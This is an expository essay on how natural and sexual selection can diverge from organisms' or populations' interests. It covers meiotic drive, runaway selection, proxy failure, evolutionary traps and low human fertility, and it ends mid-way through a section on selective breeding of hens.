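The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed in 1971 that selfish genetic elements are normally suppressed. A selfish element benefits only itself and the few genes that share its route of transmission, which Leigh called a cabal. It harms the rest of the genome, where a mutation at any of thousands of loci might suppress it. Leigh called the whole genome a "parliament of genes" in which the majority usually prevails, though genes don't literally vote or act together. Each suppressor spreads because its own carriers do better. When a driver has made males scarce, for example, sons have more offspring on average than daughters, so a suppressor that restores the production of sons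 has an immediate advantage.

Scott and West modelled "trait distorters", selfish genetic elements that gain transmission by shifting a trait away from what is best for the organism. In their model, a gene that suppresses a distorter spreads if it harms its carrier less than the distortion does. Weak distorters therefore escape suppression but do little harm, while strong ones are soon eliminated. Selection on distorters tends to favour stronger distortion, which eventually allows suppressors to spread.

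New distorters keep arising, so some distortion remains on average. Scott and West estimate that in human females, about 4 per cent of all genes would gain from a surplus of daughters. If distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the long-run average distortion is 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or about 4 per cent of what an unsuppressed distorter would cause. This helps explain why biologists can predict sex ratios by assuming that parents maximize their own fitness, even though many species have genes that distort sex ratios.

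The model leaves out drivers that only kill rival sperm and gain nothing from changing the organism's traits, and such drivers could arise anywhere in the genome. Suppressors also have to appear before the population dies out. Biologists have found none for SR in *D. pseudoobscura*, and in the single-mating experiment some populations died out within 15 generations. Taylor and Jaenike point out that drive may have removed species that could not suppress it, so living species may again be a biased sample.

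### When drive helps the population

Some drivers may be good for a population. In most species, the number of young depends more on the number of females than of males, because one male can fertilize several females. If 60 per cent of the young are daughters instead of 50 per cent, the next generation has 20 per cent more mothers for its size. Mackintosh, Pomiankowski and Scott, in *X-linked meiotic drive can boost population size and persistence*, found that an X-linked driver can make a population larger and help it last longer if the driver either stops short of taking over or distorts the sex ratio only moderately. Similarly, populations with weaker drivers kept growing in Meng and Yamashita's model.

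This benefit is a side effect of the driver's spread. An X chromosome that kills Y-bearing sperm spreads whether the extra daughters enlarge the population or leave it with too few males. So population size can't be the objective that explains why drivers spread, even where they increase it.

### Do driving genes defeat selection's objective?

The driver with a growth factor of 1.26 defeats selection's objective if that objective is mean fitness, which falls by 30 per cent, or the reproduction of individual organisms, since every carrier leaves fewer offspring. The driver succeeds if the objective is the spread of gene copies, the standard that Dawkins made famous. Only this last standard correctly predicts that the driver will spread. A biologist who counted the carriers' offspring and assumed fair inheritance would expect it to decline by 30 per cent per generation while rare. Presgraves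 and colleagues therefore regard selfish elements as a proof of principle for the gene's-eye view of evolution.

But when one gene succeeds, another can fail, as with the alleles for tall and short trunks. Selection favoured *Dox* because it killed Y-bearing sperm, and then favoured *Nmy* because it stopped *Dox* from killing them.

Extinction complicates the claim that a driver fulfils even its own objective. In Hamilton's model, a complete driver can replace every rival X chromosome and then disappear along with the last flies. This outcome fully meets the objective of gaining a larger share of the X chromosomes, but not that of having copies in the distant future, which a weaker driver would have met better. Selection within a population depends on how quickly each version gains share, though, so the stronger driver can displace the weaker one long before the shortage of males becomes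 fatal.

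## Does mate choice reward signals at the expense of survival?

A driving gene spreads because it reaches more than half of its carrier's offspring. A gene that reaches only the usual half can also spread while shortening a male's life, if it brings him enough extra mates. Darwin called selection that results from competition for mates *sexual selection* and used it to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train.

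Suppose showy males are 0.8 times as likely as plain ones to survive to breed, but the survivors get 1.5 times as many matings. A showy male's fitness relative to a plain one is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, so the trait spreads even though it lowers survival. If females carry the gene without developing the ornament, it has no effect on them. While the gene is rare, its growth factor is then the average of 1.2 in males and 1 in females, or 1.1.

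Males as a group gain nothing from being showy, because the number of females limits the number of matings. Once every male is showy, the total number of matings is the same as before, but a fifth fewer males live to breed.

### Fisher's runaway process

This arithmetic assumes the females' preference. Fisher explained in 1930 how such a preference could evolve. Suppose slightly longer tails help males fly. Females that prefer long-tailed males then have sons that survive better, so the preference spreads. Once it is common, long-tailed sons also attract more mates, and tails can keep evolving past the best length for flying. Biologists call this *runaway selection*.

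Fisher made the argument in words, and Russell Lande (1981) and Mark Kirkpatrick (1982) turned it into mathematical models. In Kirkpatrick's model, one gene determines whether males are showy or plain, and another determines whether females are choosy or indifferent. Being choosy doesn't reduce a female's survival or fertility. Suppose choosy females are twice as likely to mate with a showy male as with a plain one, while the others mate at random. If half the females are choosy, a rare showy male gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.5, times as many matings as a plain male, as in the example above.

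The model also shows how the preference spreads. If a fifth of the surviving males are showy, they father a third of the choosy females' young but only a fifth of the other females' young. Choosy females' young therefore often inherit both the gene for the preference from their mothers and the gene for the ornament from their fathers. When showy males leave more offspring than plain ones, the preference becomes more common too, although it doesn't itself improve survival or fertility.

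The ornament becomes less profitable as it spreads, because showy males compete with one another for the choosy females. If showy males survive 0.8 times as often as plain ones, the population can settle in any of these states:

| Share of females that are choosy | Share of surviving males that are showy |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 0% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 35% | 62% |
| 40% or more | 100% |

In the two middle rows, showy and plain males leave equal numbers of offspring, so neither gene has an advantage and the population stays there until chance moves it. Two populations with the same costs can therefore end up with different displays, depending on where they started. Male survival is highest when no male is showy, so selection is not maximizing it in this model.

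Lande's model treats tail length and preference as quantities that vary continuously. The strength of selection for longer tails is proportional to:

preference − k × tail length

Tail length here means centimetres beyond the best length for survival, and k is the amount of preference needed to offset the harm to survival from each extra centimetre. Because offspring tend to inherit the two traits together, the average preference rises by b for every centimetre that the average tail lengthens. If k is 0.4 and b is 0.2, each extra centimetre requires 0.4 more preference but adds only 0.2, so tails eventually stop lengthening. If b is 0.6 instead, preference rises by more than is needed, and both traits evolve faster and faster. Real tails must stop somewhere, either because the harm to survival rises more steeply or because genetic variation runs out.

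These models assume that females lose nothing by being choosy. If searching for a mate takes time or exposes females to predators, selection removes the preference at the resting points, because showy sons do no better there than plain ones. Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed in 1991 that a preference with such drawbacks can persist if mutations damage ornaments more often than they enhance them, which gives showy sons a lasting advantage.

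### Honest signals

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments can be informative because they handicap the males that grow them. Suppose a long tail brings any male 1.5 times as many matings, but multiplies a healthy male's chance of survival by 0.8 and a sickly male's by 0.5. The tail then multiplies the healthy male's fitness by 1.2 and the sickly male's by 0.75. Only healthy males benefit from long tails, so a female that prefers long tails gets a healthy mate. Other signals, called *index signals*, may be honest because the trait depends directly on the quality it indicates, so males cannot fake it.

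The ornithologist Richard Prum argues in *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017) that a display needs no link to quality, and that runaway selection may explain much of the variety of animal ornaments. John and colleagues note that some researchers treat costly signalling as a scientific principle and others as a mistake. Researchers' conclusions often depend on which parts of a system they assume to be at equilibrium.

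Males give up some survival for display whether or not their signals are honest, but females get healthier mates only if the signals are honest. *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity* (Pointer, Nash and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent study of black grouse in which males with more harmful mutations had less mating success. This is evidence that mating success is linked to genetic quality, but females may not have detected that quality from an ornament, since black grouse males also fight over display sites.

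### Signals as proxies

In John and colleagues' account of proxy failure, a regulator selects agents by a proxy for its goal. They apply this account to both mate choice and competition among newborns.

| | Mate choice by colour | Newborn opossums |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Females | The mother |
| Agents | Males | Her newborn young |
| Goal | Fit offspring | Healthy offspring |
| Proxy | Red, orange or yellow colour | Speed in reaching a teat |
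| Way to raise the proxy alone | Other pigments or special feather structures | Strong forearms at the expense of the rest of the body |

According to John and colleagues, there is pressure towards failure when a proxy affects which agents succeed and there are ways to raise it without serving the goal. Mutation will sooner or later produce some of these shortcuts. Offspring inherit them and selection can make them more common, unlike the accidents of development that can also make a phenotype misleading.

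Biologists often consider colours based on carotenoid pigments to be honest signals of a male's condition. But some male fish produce similar colours with other pigments, which may be easier to make, and some male birds have feather structures that make their colours look stronger without more pigment. Females cannot always see the difference. To show that the signal has failed, researchers would also need to find that colour has become a worse guide to a male's quality. It might not have, because a male able to grow elaborate feathers might also be in good condition.

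Some marsupial mothers bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns have to crawl to the pouch and attach themselves to a teat. In 1920 the zoologist Carl Hartman reported 18 newborn Virginia opossums competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that this race lets the mother screen her young for quality, and that it favours newborns that put too much growth into their forearms. A less healthy newborn with strong forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown more evenly.

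Selection can also escalate a signal. In some species, mothers use a hormone early in pregnancy as a sign of whether an embryo is viable. In primates and horses, embryos evolved to make a hormone that mimics it, and mothers evolved to require higher levels. Human embryos now produce very large amounts. John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a "proxy treadmill".

Mating signals do not always become misleading, even when there is pressure towards it. A female that chooses mates by misleading signals has less successful young, so selection favours females that respond to more reliable ones. John and colleagues argue that this selection on the regulator, here the female, limits how far the proxy can drift from the goal.

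### Are these really failures?

A commentary published with the article denied that runaway selection or the marsupial race is a failure. It argued that a peahen's true goal is to have the most grandchildren, not the longest-lived sons. A peahen that chose a healthy, dull male would have healthy, dull sons, and few females would mate with them. A large tail is therefore an accurate guide to reproductive success, even if it shortens the sons' lives.

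The argument works while showy males have the advantage, because a female that chooses one can then expect more grandchildren. At the equilibria of Kirkpatrick's model, showy and plain sons do equally well, so choosing a showy male doesn't change how many grandchildren a female can expect, unless the search itself lowers her fitness.

One can make the same defence for the marsupials. A newborn that wins a teat but dies before breeding leaves no descendants, so selection should favour the forearms that give it the best overall chance of growing up to breed. According to the commentary, this is also the mother's goal, but that overlooks competition between siblings. Suppose an ordinary newborn with a teat has a 50 per cent chance of growing up to breed. One with stronger forearms has only a 40 per cent chance, but takes the teat from an ordinary full sibling. By the logic of Hamilton's rule,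 strong forearms spread, because the newborn's gain of 0.4 exceeds half its sibling's loss of 0.5. The mother loses, because the young on that teat is now less likely to survive and breed.

In their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (2024), Braganza, John and colleagues accept the argument about peahens as valid and important, but still think it is worth asking whether a proxy reflects some underlying value or only its own popularity. They imagine a second island, where predators catch peacocks with long tails and runaway selection never starts. All else being equal, the birds there waste less on display and have a higher average fitness. They also cite Prum's example of the club-winged manakin, a bird whose males may have won mates with their modified wings while the species as a whole survived less well.

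The two sides agree about what happens to the birds but disagree over whether to judge a peahen's choice by her sons' survival, the number of her grandchildren or the average fitness of the population. Pernu's objection that natural selection has no further standard that it could fail to meet doesn't settle the disagreement, because the goal here belongs to the females.

### How competition among males affects females

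Population growth usually depends more on females than on males, as *The stagnation paradox* (2021) notes. A population can therefore lose a fifth of its males to ornaments that reduce survival and still grow as fast as before, provided that the remaining males can fertilize all the females. The effect on the population depends largely on how sexual selection affects females.

Mate choice can improve survival by helping to remove harmful mutations. Suppose a mutation lowers survival by 2 per cent in both sexes. If it also reduces males' matings by 10 per cent, selection removes it about three and a half times as fast. Such mutations then end up only about 29 per cent as common, and females benefit even though most of the extra selection falls on males.

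Sexual selection can also harm females, through *sexual conflict*. *Stronger net selection on males across animals* (2021) describes two forms. In one, selection favours male traits that harm females, such as harassment, and females evolve resistance. In the other, both sexes share a trait but do best with different versions of it, so genes that benefit fathers can harm their daughters.

Brett Holland and William Rice tested the first form in 1999 with the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They let some populations mate promiscuously and assigned each fly in others a single random partner. A monogamous male can have young only through his partner, so harming her lowers his reproduction too. In the monogamous populations, males evolved to be less harmful, females became less resistant to harm, and the reproductive rate rose. Critics suggested that inbreeding or accidental selection might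 explain the results. Rice and Holland tested these alternatives quantitatively in *Experimentally Enforced Monogamy* (2005) and rejected them.

### Flour beetles and harmful mutations

Alyson Lumley and colleagues found the opposite effect on populations of flour beetles in 2015. They kept three lines in which each of 12 females lived with five males, and three lines of 20 monogamous pairs. Both kinds of line had an effective population size of 40, so drift and inbreeding should have affected them about equally. After 54 generations, the researchers founded families from each line and mated brothers with sisters until many families died out. Families from the lines with competing males survived longer, with about half the risk of extinction in a given generation as families from the monogamous lines.

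After 156 generations, or about 15 years, Pointer and colleagues looked for the genetic cause by sequencing beetles from all six lines and counting mutations likely to damage proteins. On the chromosomes other than the X, lines with competing males had fewer of these mutations, and the difference was clearest for mutations that cut proteins short. Overall genetic diversity was about the same. The number of harmful mutations predicted extinction better than the mating system did.

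This is good evidence for the removal of mutations, but it comes from only six small lines. The researchers also compared mutations in generation 156 with extinctions among families founded 102 generations earlier, so they had to assume that the differences between lines had lasted. This benefit should be easiest to see in small populations, because inbreeding exposes harmful mutations that would otherwise stay hidden.

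Other experiments have not found such a benefit. In *Sexual selection, genomic evolution and population fitness in Drosophila pseudoobscura*, Leigh, Thorpe and colleagues (2025) compared flies after about 200 generations of monogamy or multiple mating and found a similar overall load of harmful mutations in both groups. *Experimental Evolution Under Biased Sex Ratios* (2026) reports that bulb mites kept for 28 generations with a surplus of males lost no more of their rare, probably harmful mutations than mites kept with a surplus of females. Females from the two groups laid similar numbers of eggs, and males from the male-biased lines were unexpectedly less harmful to females.

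### The combined experiments

*Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness* (Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman, 2019) combined 459 results from 65 experiments that strengthened, weakened or removed sexual selection. On average, sexual selection improved fitness-related traits by 0.24 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.055 to 0.43). For the traits most closely tied to population growth, such as the number of offspring, their viability and extinction rates, the improvement was only 0.13, and under a second statistical method it was not clearly different from zero. Immunity was worse under sexual selection.

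The effects behind the average differed greatly between experiments. An excess of small studies with large positive effects also suggests that some unfavourable results may have gone unpublished. Most of the experiments used invertebrates that are easy to keep in a laboratory, and many compared sexual selection with enforced monogamy, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an already large ornament grows larger.

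Females gained more than males, especially under stressful conditions such as poor food. One explanation is that in a stable environment, selection has already established most genes that are good for both sexes, so much of the remaining variation helps one sex and harms the other. In a new or harsh environment, the same genes are more likely to help both, so choosing successful males also benefits daughters.

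Stress doesn't always make sexual selection beneficial, though. *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size* (2026) reports that selection linked to aggressive males made populations smaller and hindered their recovery after heat stress. Fighting can kill males, and males can injure females or stop them from laying eggs.

### Fossils and living species

Comparisons between species can reveal harms that short experiments miss. Ostracods are small crustaceans with hard shells that fossilize well. In one large group, males have longer shells than females. The usual explanation is that males need room for copulatory organs that can fill a third of the body (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2017, *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism*). Researchers can therefore use shell shape to estimate how much extinct males invested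 in reproduction. In 2018 Martins and colleagues reported that fossil species whose males invested more had higher extinction rates.

Hasegawa and Arai (2017), in *Sexually dimorphic swallows have higher extinction risk*, found a similar pattern among 72 living species of swallows and martins. Species in which the sexes differed in plumage or tail length were more likely to be threatened. Only five species were threatened, however, so the result depends heavily on a few cases. *Fighting Through the Heat* (2025) cites studies of birds and mammals that do not fit the pattern, and others in which populations with more elaborate males did better after human disturbance.

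These comparisons also have other possible explanations, because species with elaborate males may differ from other species in habitat, diet or range. The fossils show which species disappeared, but not whether the males' investment caused the extinctions.

### What might reconcile the evidence

Sexual selection can both remove harmful mutations and increase conflict, and whether females benefit overall can depend on how many mutations there are to remove. Suppose that harmful mutations reduce females' reproductive output by 20 per cent in a small, inbred population, and that sexual selection shrinks this loss to 6 per cent but adds harassment that cuts output by 5 per cent. Females' output rises from 80 to about 89 per cent of the maximum. In a large population where mutations reduce output by only 4 per cent, the same proportional improvement and the same harassment lower it from 96 to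 about 94 per cent.

*Male-benefit sexually antagonistic genotypes show elevated vulnerability to inbreeding* (2017) found that families with genes that favour males at females' expense were more likely to die out when inbred. Strong selection on males could therefore remove many mutations that harm both sexes but leave genes that make the population more vulnerable to inbreeding.

Laboratory experiments may miss some of the harm that ornaments and weapons do. Flour beetles in a jar have plenty of food and no predators, whereas wild males must carry their ornaments through droughts and cold winters. An ornament that males could once survive with can also become a burden if conditions change faster than it can shrink, the danger Julian Huxley saw in such traits. This could help explain why large male investment is linked to extinction in fossils even though competition among males protected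 beetles in the laboratory.

In all these cases, selection among males depends on their success relative to one another. A male beetle with few harmful mutations gets more matings than his four rivals whether or not his success helps the population survive. A male fruit fly that harms females can outcompete his rivals even if the females lay fewer eggs as a result.

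## Do evolved organisms pursue fitness themselves?

The commentary that defended the peahen's choice described her true goal as having the most grandchildren. Biologists usually mean such language only as an analogy, but some researchers claim that behaviour, at least in people, adjusts to each new situation in whatever way leaves the most descendants.

The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argued that no organism has a general drive to maximize fitness. Selection favoured mechanisms such as an eye that focuses light or a taste for sugar because each solved a particular problem that ancestors faced. None of them has reproduction in general as its aim. Symons compared a general fitness drive to a chess program whose only rule was "win", which would have no way of choosing a move.

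The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides made a similar case in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). An animal has its genes from conception, so its present circumstances can't explain why it inherited the mechanisms it has. They argue that it behaves adaptively only as far as the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to those mechanisms. They think it is a mistake to infer that selection and mechanisms in the brain share a goal because selection looks like goal-seeking and some of those mechanisms really do seek goals. Supporters of this view often say that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximize fitness.

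For most of human history, sweetness was a good sign of ripe fruit or honey, which supplied energy that was often hard to get. People who liked sweet things ate better and left more descendants. Those descendants inherited the liking, not a desire for offspring or even for energy, so an artificially sweetened drink tastes good to them although it supplies almost no energy. Symons adds that the taste is an adaptation whether or not it does anyone good now. The taste may harm fitness less than health, because the diseases that come with too much sugar often appear after people have had their children.

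### Why fitness is a poor guide to action

An animal that tried to maximize its fitness would need to tell whether it was succeeding, and Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue in *Origins of Domain Specificity* that it couldn't. Fitness depends on how common the animal's genes are in later generations, but the animal has to act before then.

Their best example is help between relatives. A woman can't tell by looking at her full brother how much to help him, and she can't learn from later events whether she helped too much. Her family can't teach her either, because they each have an interest in teaching her a different rule. Suppose her help would bring her brother the equivalent of one extra child. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours her helping if she would lose less than half a child of her own. Her mother is equally related to both of them, so selection favours mothers who urge her to help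 whenever she would lose less than one child. It favours brothers who urge her to help whenever she would lose less than two.

What counts as a mistake also differs from one part of life to another. An animal that worked out that sex leads to offspring might conclude it should mate at every opportunity, even with its siblings. If it then learned to avoid sex with relatives, it might also avoid helping them, which would be another mistake. A specific distaste for sex with siblings prevents the first mistake without causing the second.

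Selection can produce such a distaste even though no individual could discover the need for it. Inherited designs succeed or fail over thousands of generations and millions of lives, and even a slight advantage can eventually make one universal. But this process takes far too long to guide anyone's daily choices. *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), another commentary on John and colleagues' article, concludes that an animal's goals must therefore rest on patterns of reward. Addictive and useful choices are rewarding in the same way and differ only in when the rewards come.

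These arguments rule out a mind that has the goal of fitness and nothing else, but they are less convincing against a mind that has this goal among many others. A person can decide to have as many surviving grandchildren as possible and use ordinary knowledge, affection and caution to do so. Symons's chess program would work quite well if someone added a method of searching through moves to the rule "win". The goal of fitness may be rare simply because it would have added little to the fitness of ancestors who already enjoyed sex and loved their children.

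### People who adjust to their circumstances

Human behavioural ecologists study how people's decisions affect their reproduction, and they assume that behaviour adapts flexibly to its surroundings. In 1988 one of them, Robin Dunbar, suggested that all the social systems within a species might result from applying a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, in different circumstances.

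Many of their findings fit this picture. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (2025), !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children longer where there are more predators, which delays the next conception. In a range of pre-industrial societies, richer men have more children. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that Yanomamö men in the Amazon who had killed someone had more children, on average, than other men their age. John and Stamati Crook concluded the same year that marriages of one woman to several husbands had raised reproductive success in some of the conditions Tibetans have faced.

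Symons did not dispute such counts but denied that they reveal anything about how the mind works. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but we wouldn't infer from this that the mind has a mechanism for avoiding trucks, let alone one for maximizing fitness. Counts of offspring can also mislead. Even if fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may leave the fewest young because they were the sickest to begin with. And even if behaviour matched fitness perfectly, many different kinds of mind could produce that behaviour.

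Kushnick, Hanowell and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for convergent evolution of maternal care heuristics*, came closer to testing the mechanisms. They asked people in industrialized and small-scale societies how a hypothetical mother would probably treat her child, and varied facts about the mother and child that would affect fitness. The answers can show which facts people take into account, but they are judgements about somebody else and don't show that anyone is trying to leave descendants.

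A behavioural ecologist can reply that a chess program also only executes instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it plays to win. Both descriptions can be true, since one explains how the program works and the other what its moves achieve. But the comparison fails in unfamiliar situations. A good chess program still finds strong moves in positions nobody has reached before, because it evaluates each position. If people evaluated their options by fitness, they too should still leave many descendants after their surroundings changed, whereas if they execute adaptations, they should keep doing what used to work.

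Much of the evidence for flexible adjustment comes from small-scale societies, where the two views often predict the same behaviour. The views disagree most about industrial populations, which researchers long neglected but have begun to study more. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* (2016) suggests that behavioural ecologists neglected these populations partly because they assumed that people with so few children were unlikely to be maximizing fitness.

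### Evolutionary traps

In an *evolutionary trap*, a cue that once led animals to a good result now leads them to a bad one because the environment has changed. Biologists call it an *ecological trap* if the cue guides where animals choose to live or breed. *Evolution of the polycrisis*, a review of evolutionary traps in human societies, notes that researchers who study people usually say "mismatch" instead.

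Many water insects find places to lay their eggs by looking for polarized light, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction, as they do after reflecting off water. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes insects that lay their eggs on roads and buildings, where the eggs die. These surfaces polarize light more strongly than streams do, and the insects use no other test for water, so the surfaces attract them more than streams do.

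Other animals make similar mistakes. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* reports that fish, turtles and seabirds swallow plastic waste because it resembles their prey in colour, shape and movement. In Australia, male jewel beetles have tried to mate with brown beer bottles, which look like very large females.

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage an unchanged preference can do. Suppose a species of bird can nest in meadows or scrub. A female that nests in a meadow leaves on average 1.2 daughters that grow up to breed, and one that nests in scrub leaves 1.05. The birds prefer tall grass, so 80 per cent of them nest in meadows. Then farmers start mowing the meadows before the chicks can fly, which cuts the figure there to 0.5 but leaves the grass looking the same in spring.

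| | Daughters per female in meadows | Daughters per female in scrub | Average if 80% nest in meadows | Average if birds choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mowing | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| After mowing | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Before the mowing, the preference helped the population grow. Afterwards it is worse than having no preference, and the population falls to about 8 per cent of its original size within five generations. If the farmers had ploughed up the meadows completely, every bird would have had to nest in scrub, and the population would have kept growing as long as the scrub had room.

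Selection now works against the old preference, so evolutionary rescue is possible. If 100 of 10,000 females had inherited a preference for scrub, their descendants would eventually take over, but the population would fall to about 200 before it began to recover. Selection itself caused the decline of the overcautious prey, whereas here the farmers cause the decline and selection is too slow to prevent it.

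Learning can change behavior faster than selection can, but only in animals that get more than one chance to respond. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps give an animal only one chance in its life. For example, an insect that lays all its eggs on a road and then dies can't use the experience to choose a better site.

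A preference can also become harmful without any outside change. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) kept spider mites for ten generations and selected them for their choice of host plant. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato at both the start and the end, but by the end cucumber had become the wrong choice. Mortier and Bonte attribute this to the mites' own adaptation during the experiment.

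Symons discusses a trap that caught the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, where tobacco and cannabis had recently arrived. Robert Bailey reported in 1985 that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, which obviously harmed their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to have wives. Symons did not find this puzzling, because he saw no reason to expect smoking to be adaptive.

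### Human fertility

Low human fertility is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that people maximize fitness. The United Nations estimated that women worldwide would have about 2.25 children each at 2024 birth rates, down from 3.3 at 1990 rates. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level a population needs to replace itself, and South Korea was at about 0.75.

Poverty doesn't explain these numbers, since fertility has fallen furthest in countries where parents could easily feed more children. Richer people within a country often have fewer children too. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* studied a group of Chilean women past childbearing age, who had 2.67 children on average, and found that women of higher social position had fewer children.

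A small family might still be the best strategy in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and if those children grow rich and have large families, the parents could end up with more great-grandchildren than neighbours who had five. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this with 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009.

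Small families did produce more successful children. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also richer and more likely to go to university. Their grandchildren had similar but weaker advantages. The benefit was greatest in families that were already well off.

But the descendants of small families did not go on to have more children. Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness from the number of further children each living descendant could expect to have, weighted by relatedness. Estimated fitness rose in an almost straight line with the number of children a person had, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. People had only 1.7 children on average, so most had far fewer children than the number that would have left the most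 descendants.

The number of children correlated with estimated fitness at 0.84, and the number of grandchildren at 0.97. Part of each correlation is automatic, as with the sparrows' recruits. The straight-line relationship is better evidence, because it means that children from large families reproduced about as well as children from small ones. But parents who value large families may pass that attitude on, which could hide a reproductive disadvantage of having many siblings.

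Richer families also had their children later. This is a disadvantage in a growing population, as in the earlier examples of late breeders, but it can help in a shrinking one. If each woman leaves 0.9 daughters on average, a family line with a new generation every 25 years falls to 66 per cent of its size in a century, while one with a new generation every 33 years falls to about 73 per cent.

Later work supports the main result. Bolund and colleagues (2017) used Finnish family trees to test whether genes that increase the number of children also increase the number of grandchildren. The genetic correlation between the two was 0.79 to 0.92, and tended to be lower among people with fewer resources. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviewed the search for a reproductive benefit from small families and found no evidence of one yet.

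The trade-off between the number of children and their prospects may have been real when life was harder. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) reports evidence of it in three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. Some theorists therefore suggest that wealthy lines with few children gain their advantage in rare disasters, when poorer families die out. Sweden had no such disaster between 1915 and 2009, so the Uppsala records can't rule out this idea. But Colleran notes that modellers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which low-fertility lines do better.

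### Three explanations

Researchers who accept that small families lower fitness still disagree about why people have them.

| Explanation | What people pursue | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Sex and status | Contraception and prosperity broke the link between these and reproduction |
| Investment in offspring | Successful children | Wage economies began to reward long and expensive education |
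| Cultural transmission | What respected people around them pursue | Schools, mass media and wider social networks spread new ideals |

Contraception makes it easier to have a small family, but it doesn't explain why people want one. This makes the simplest mismatch explanation incomplete, which is that selection gave people a desire for sex rather than for children, and contraception let them have sex without having children. Withdrawal, which needs no technology, played a large part in many fertility declines. In sub-Saharan Africa, women who use contraception often have more children than women who don't, perhaps because they use it to space births rather than prevent them.

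The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed that people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to balance the number of their children against these goals. In the past, wealth and status led to more surviving descendants. In a modern economy, almost all children survive anyway and parents can spend nearly unlimited amounts on education, so the same striving leads to small families. The Uppsala results fit this account well, since small families made the children more successful but did not lead to extra descendants. Kaplan's account also describes a form of mismatch, in which the old cue is status instead of sex.

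Cultural explanations for small families rely on people learning from others besides their parents. A teacher with one child may influence a thousand pupils. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd argued that people who reach influential positions have often put off having children to get there, and that others then copy their way of life, including their small families. Lesley Newson and colleagues pointed to the loss of relatives from people's social networks, assuming that relatives give one another slightly more encouragement to have children than friends and colleagues do. These models can explain why small families spread to neighbouring groups that are still poor and have little schooling. They explain less well how family size began to fall, because most assume that high-status people already have fewer children.

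The cultural and investment explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. A couple that imitates its successful neighbours may be following a fashion, or may be using the neighbours' choices as evidence of how much children now cost to raise. Colleran suggests that different causes may have started, spread and maintained the decline in fertility, so the explanations could both be true.

### Not wanting fitness and not achieving it

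People can have low fertility because they don't want descendants or because they fail to have the ones they want. An organism can also leave many descendants without wanting any.

| | Leaves many descendants | Leaves few descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Wants descendants | A couple who set out to found a large family and do | A couple who want children and cannot have them |
| Wants other things | A bird in the meadow before mowing | A bird in the meadow after mowing, or a couple who use contraception to pursue careers |

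The bird and the couple with careers are in the same box, but they are different kinds of evidence. The bird gets no warning that its chicks will die, and it would behave the same way whether it wanted descendants and was mistaken about grass or wanted only to nest in tall grass. The couple know what contraception does. Symons pointed out that most people choose to have far fewer children than they know they could, since everybody knows of families with ordinary incomes and many more children. Contraception is therefore better evidence than any trap is that an evolved creature need not have fitness as its main goal, which is why it appears so often in arguments about AI.

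It doesn't show that people are indifferent to having descendants. Most people want some children and care a lot about how they fare. If parents want a few successful children, then the Uppsala parents who had small families largely got what they wanted. They failed only at leaving as many descendants as possible, which few of them were trying to do.

Selection could still strengthen the desire for children. If people who want large families pass that wish on, through genes or upbringing, the wish should become more common. Old Order Anabaptist communities in the United States, including the Amish, have kept high fertility in a low-fertility country. In a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues, large families eventually become dominant when children reliably inherit their parents' preferences. Small families last in the model only if new ways of life that favour them appear faster than selection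 removes the people who adopt them.

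## What happens when people choose the selection criterion?

Nobody gave natural selection the task of producing large families, so anyone who calls a small family a failure has to supply the standard. A poultry breeder, by contrast, starts with an aim, such as getting more eggs from the farm. The breeder picks a criterion, such as the number of eggs each hen lays, and breeds from the birds that score best. Counting the farm's eggs then shows how far the result falls short of the aim. Programmers who evolve software work in much the same way.

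### Hens selected by the cage

Many egg farms keep several hens to a cage, where the birds peck one another, sometimes to death. Farmers limit the damage by trimming beaks and dimming the lights. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt to breed hens better suited to these cages. Starting in 1982 with White Leghorns, Muir caged the daughters of each father together and left their beaks intact. He then selected or rejected each cage as a whole for breeding, based on how the group had done.

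| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
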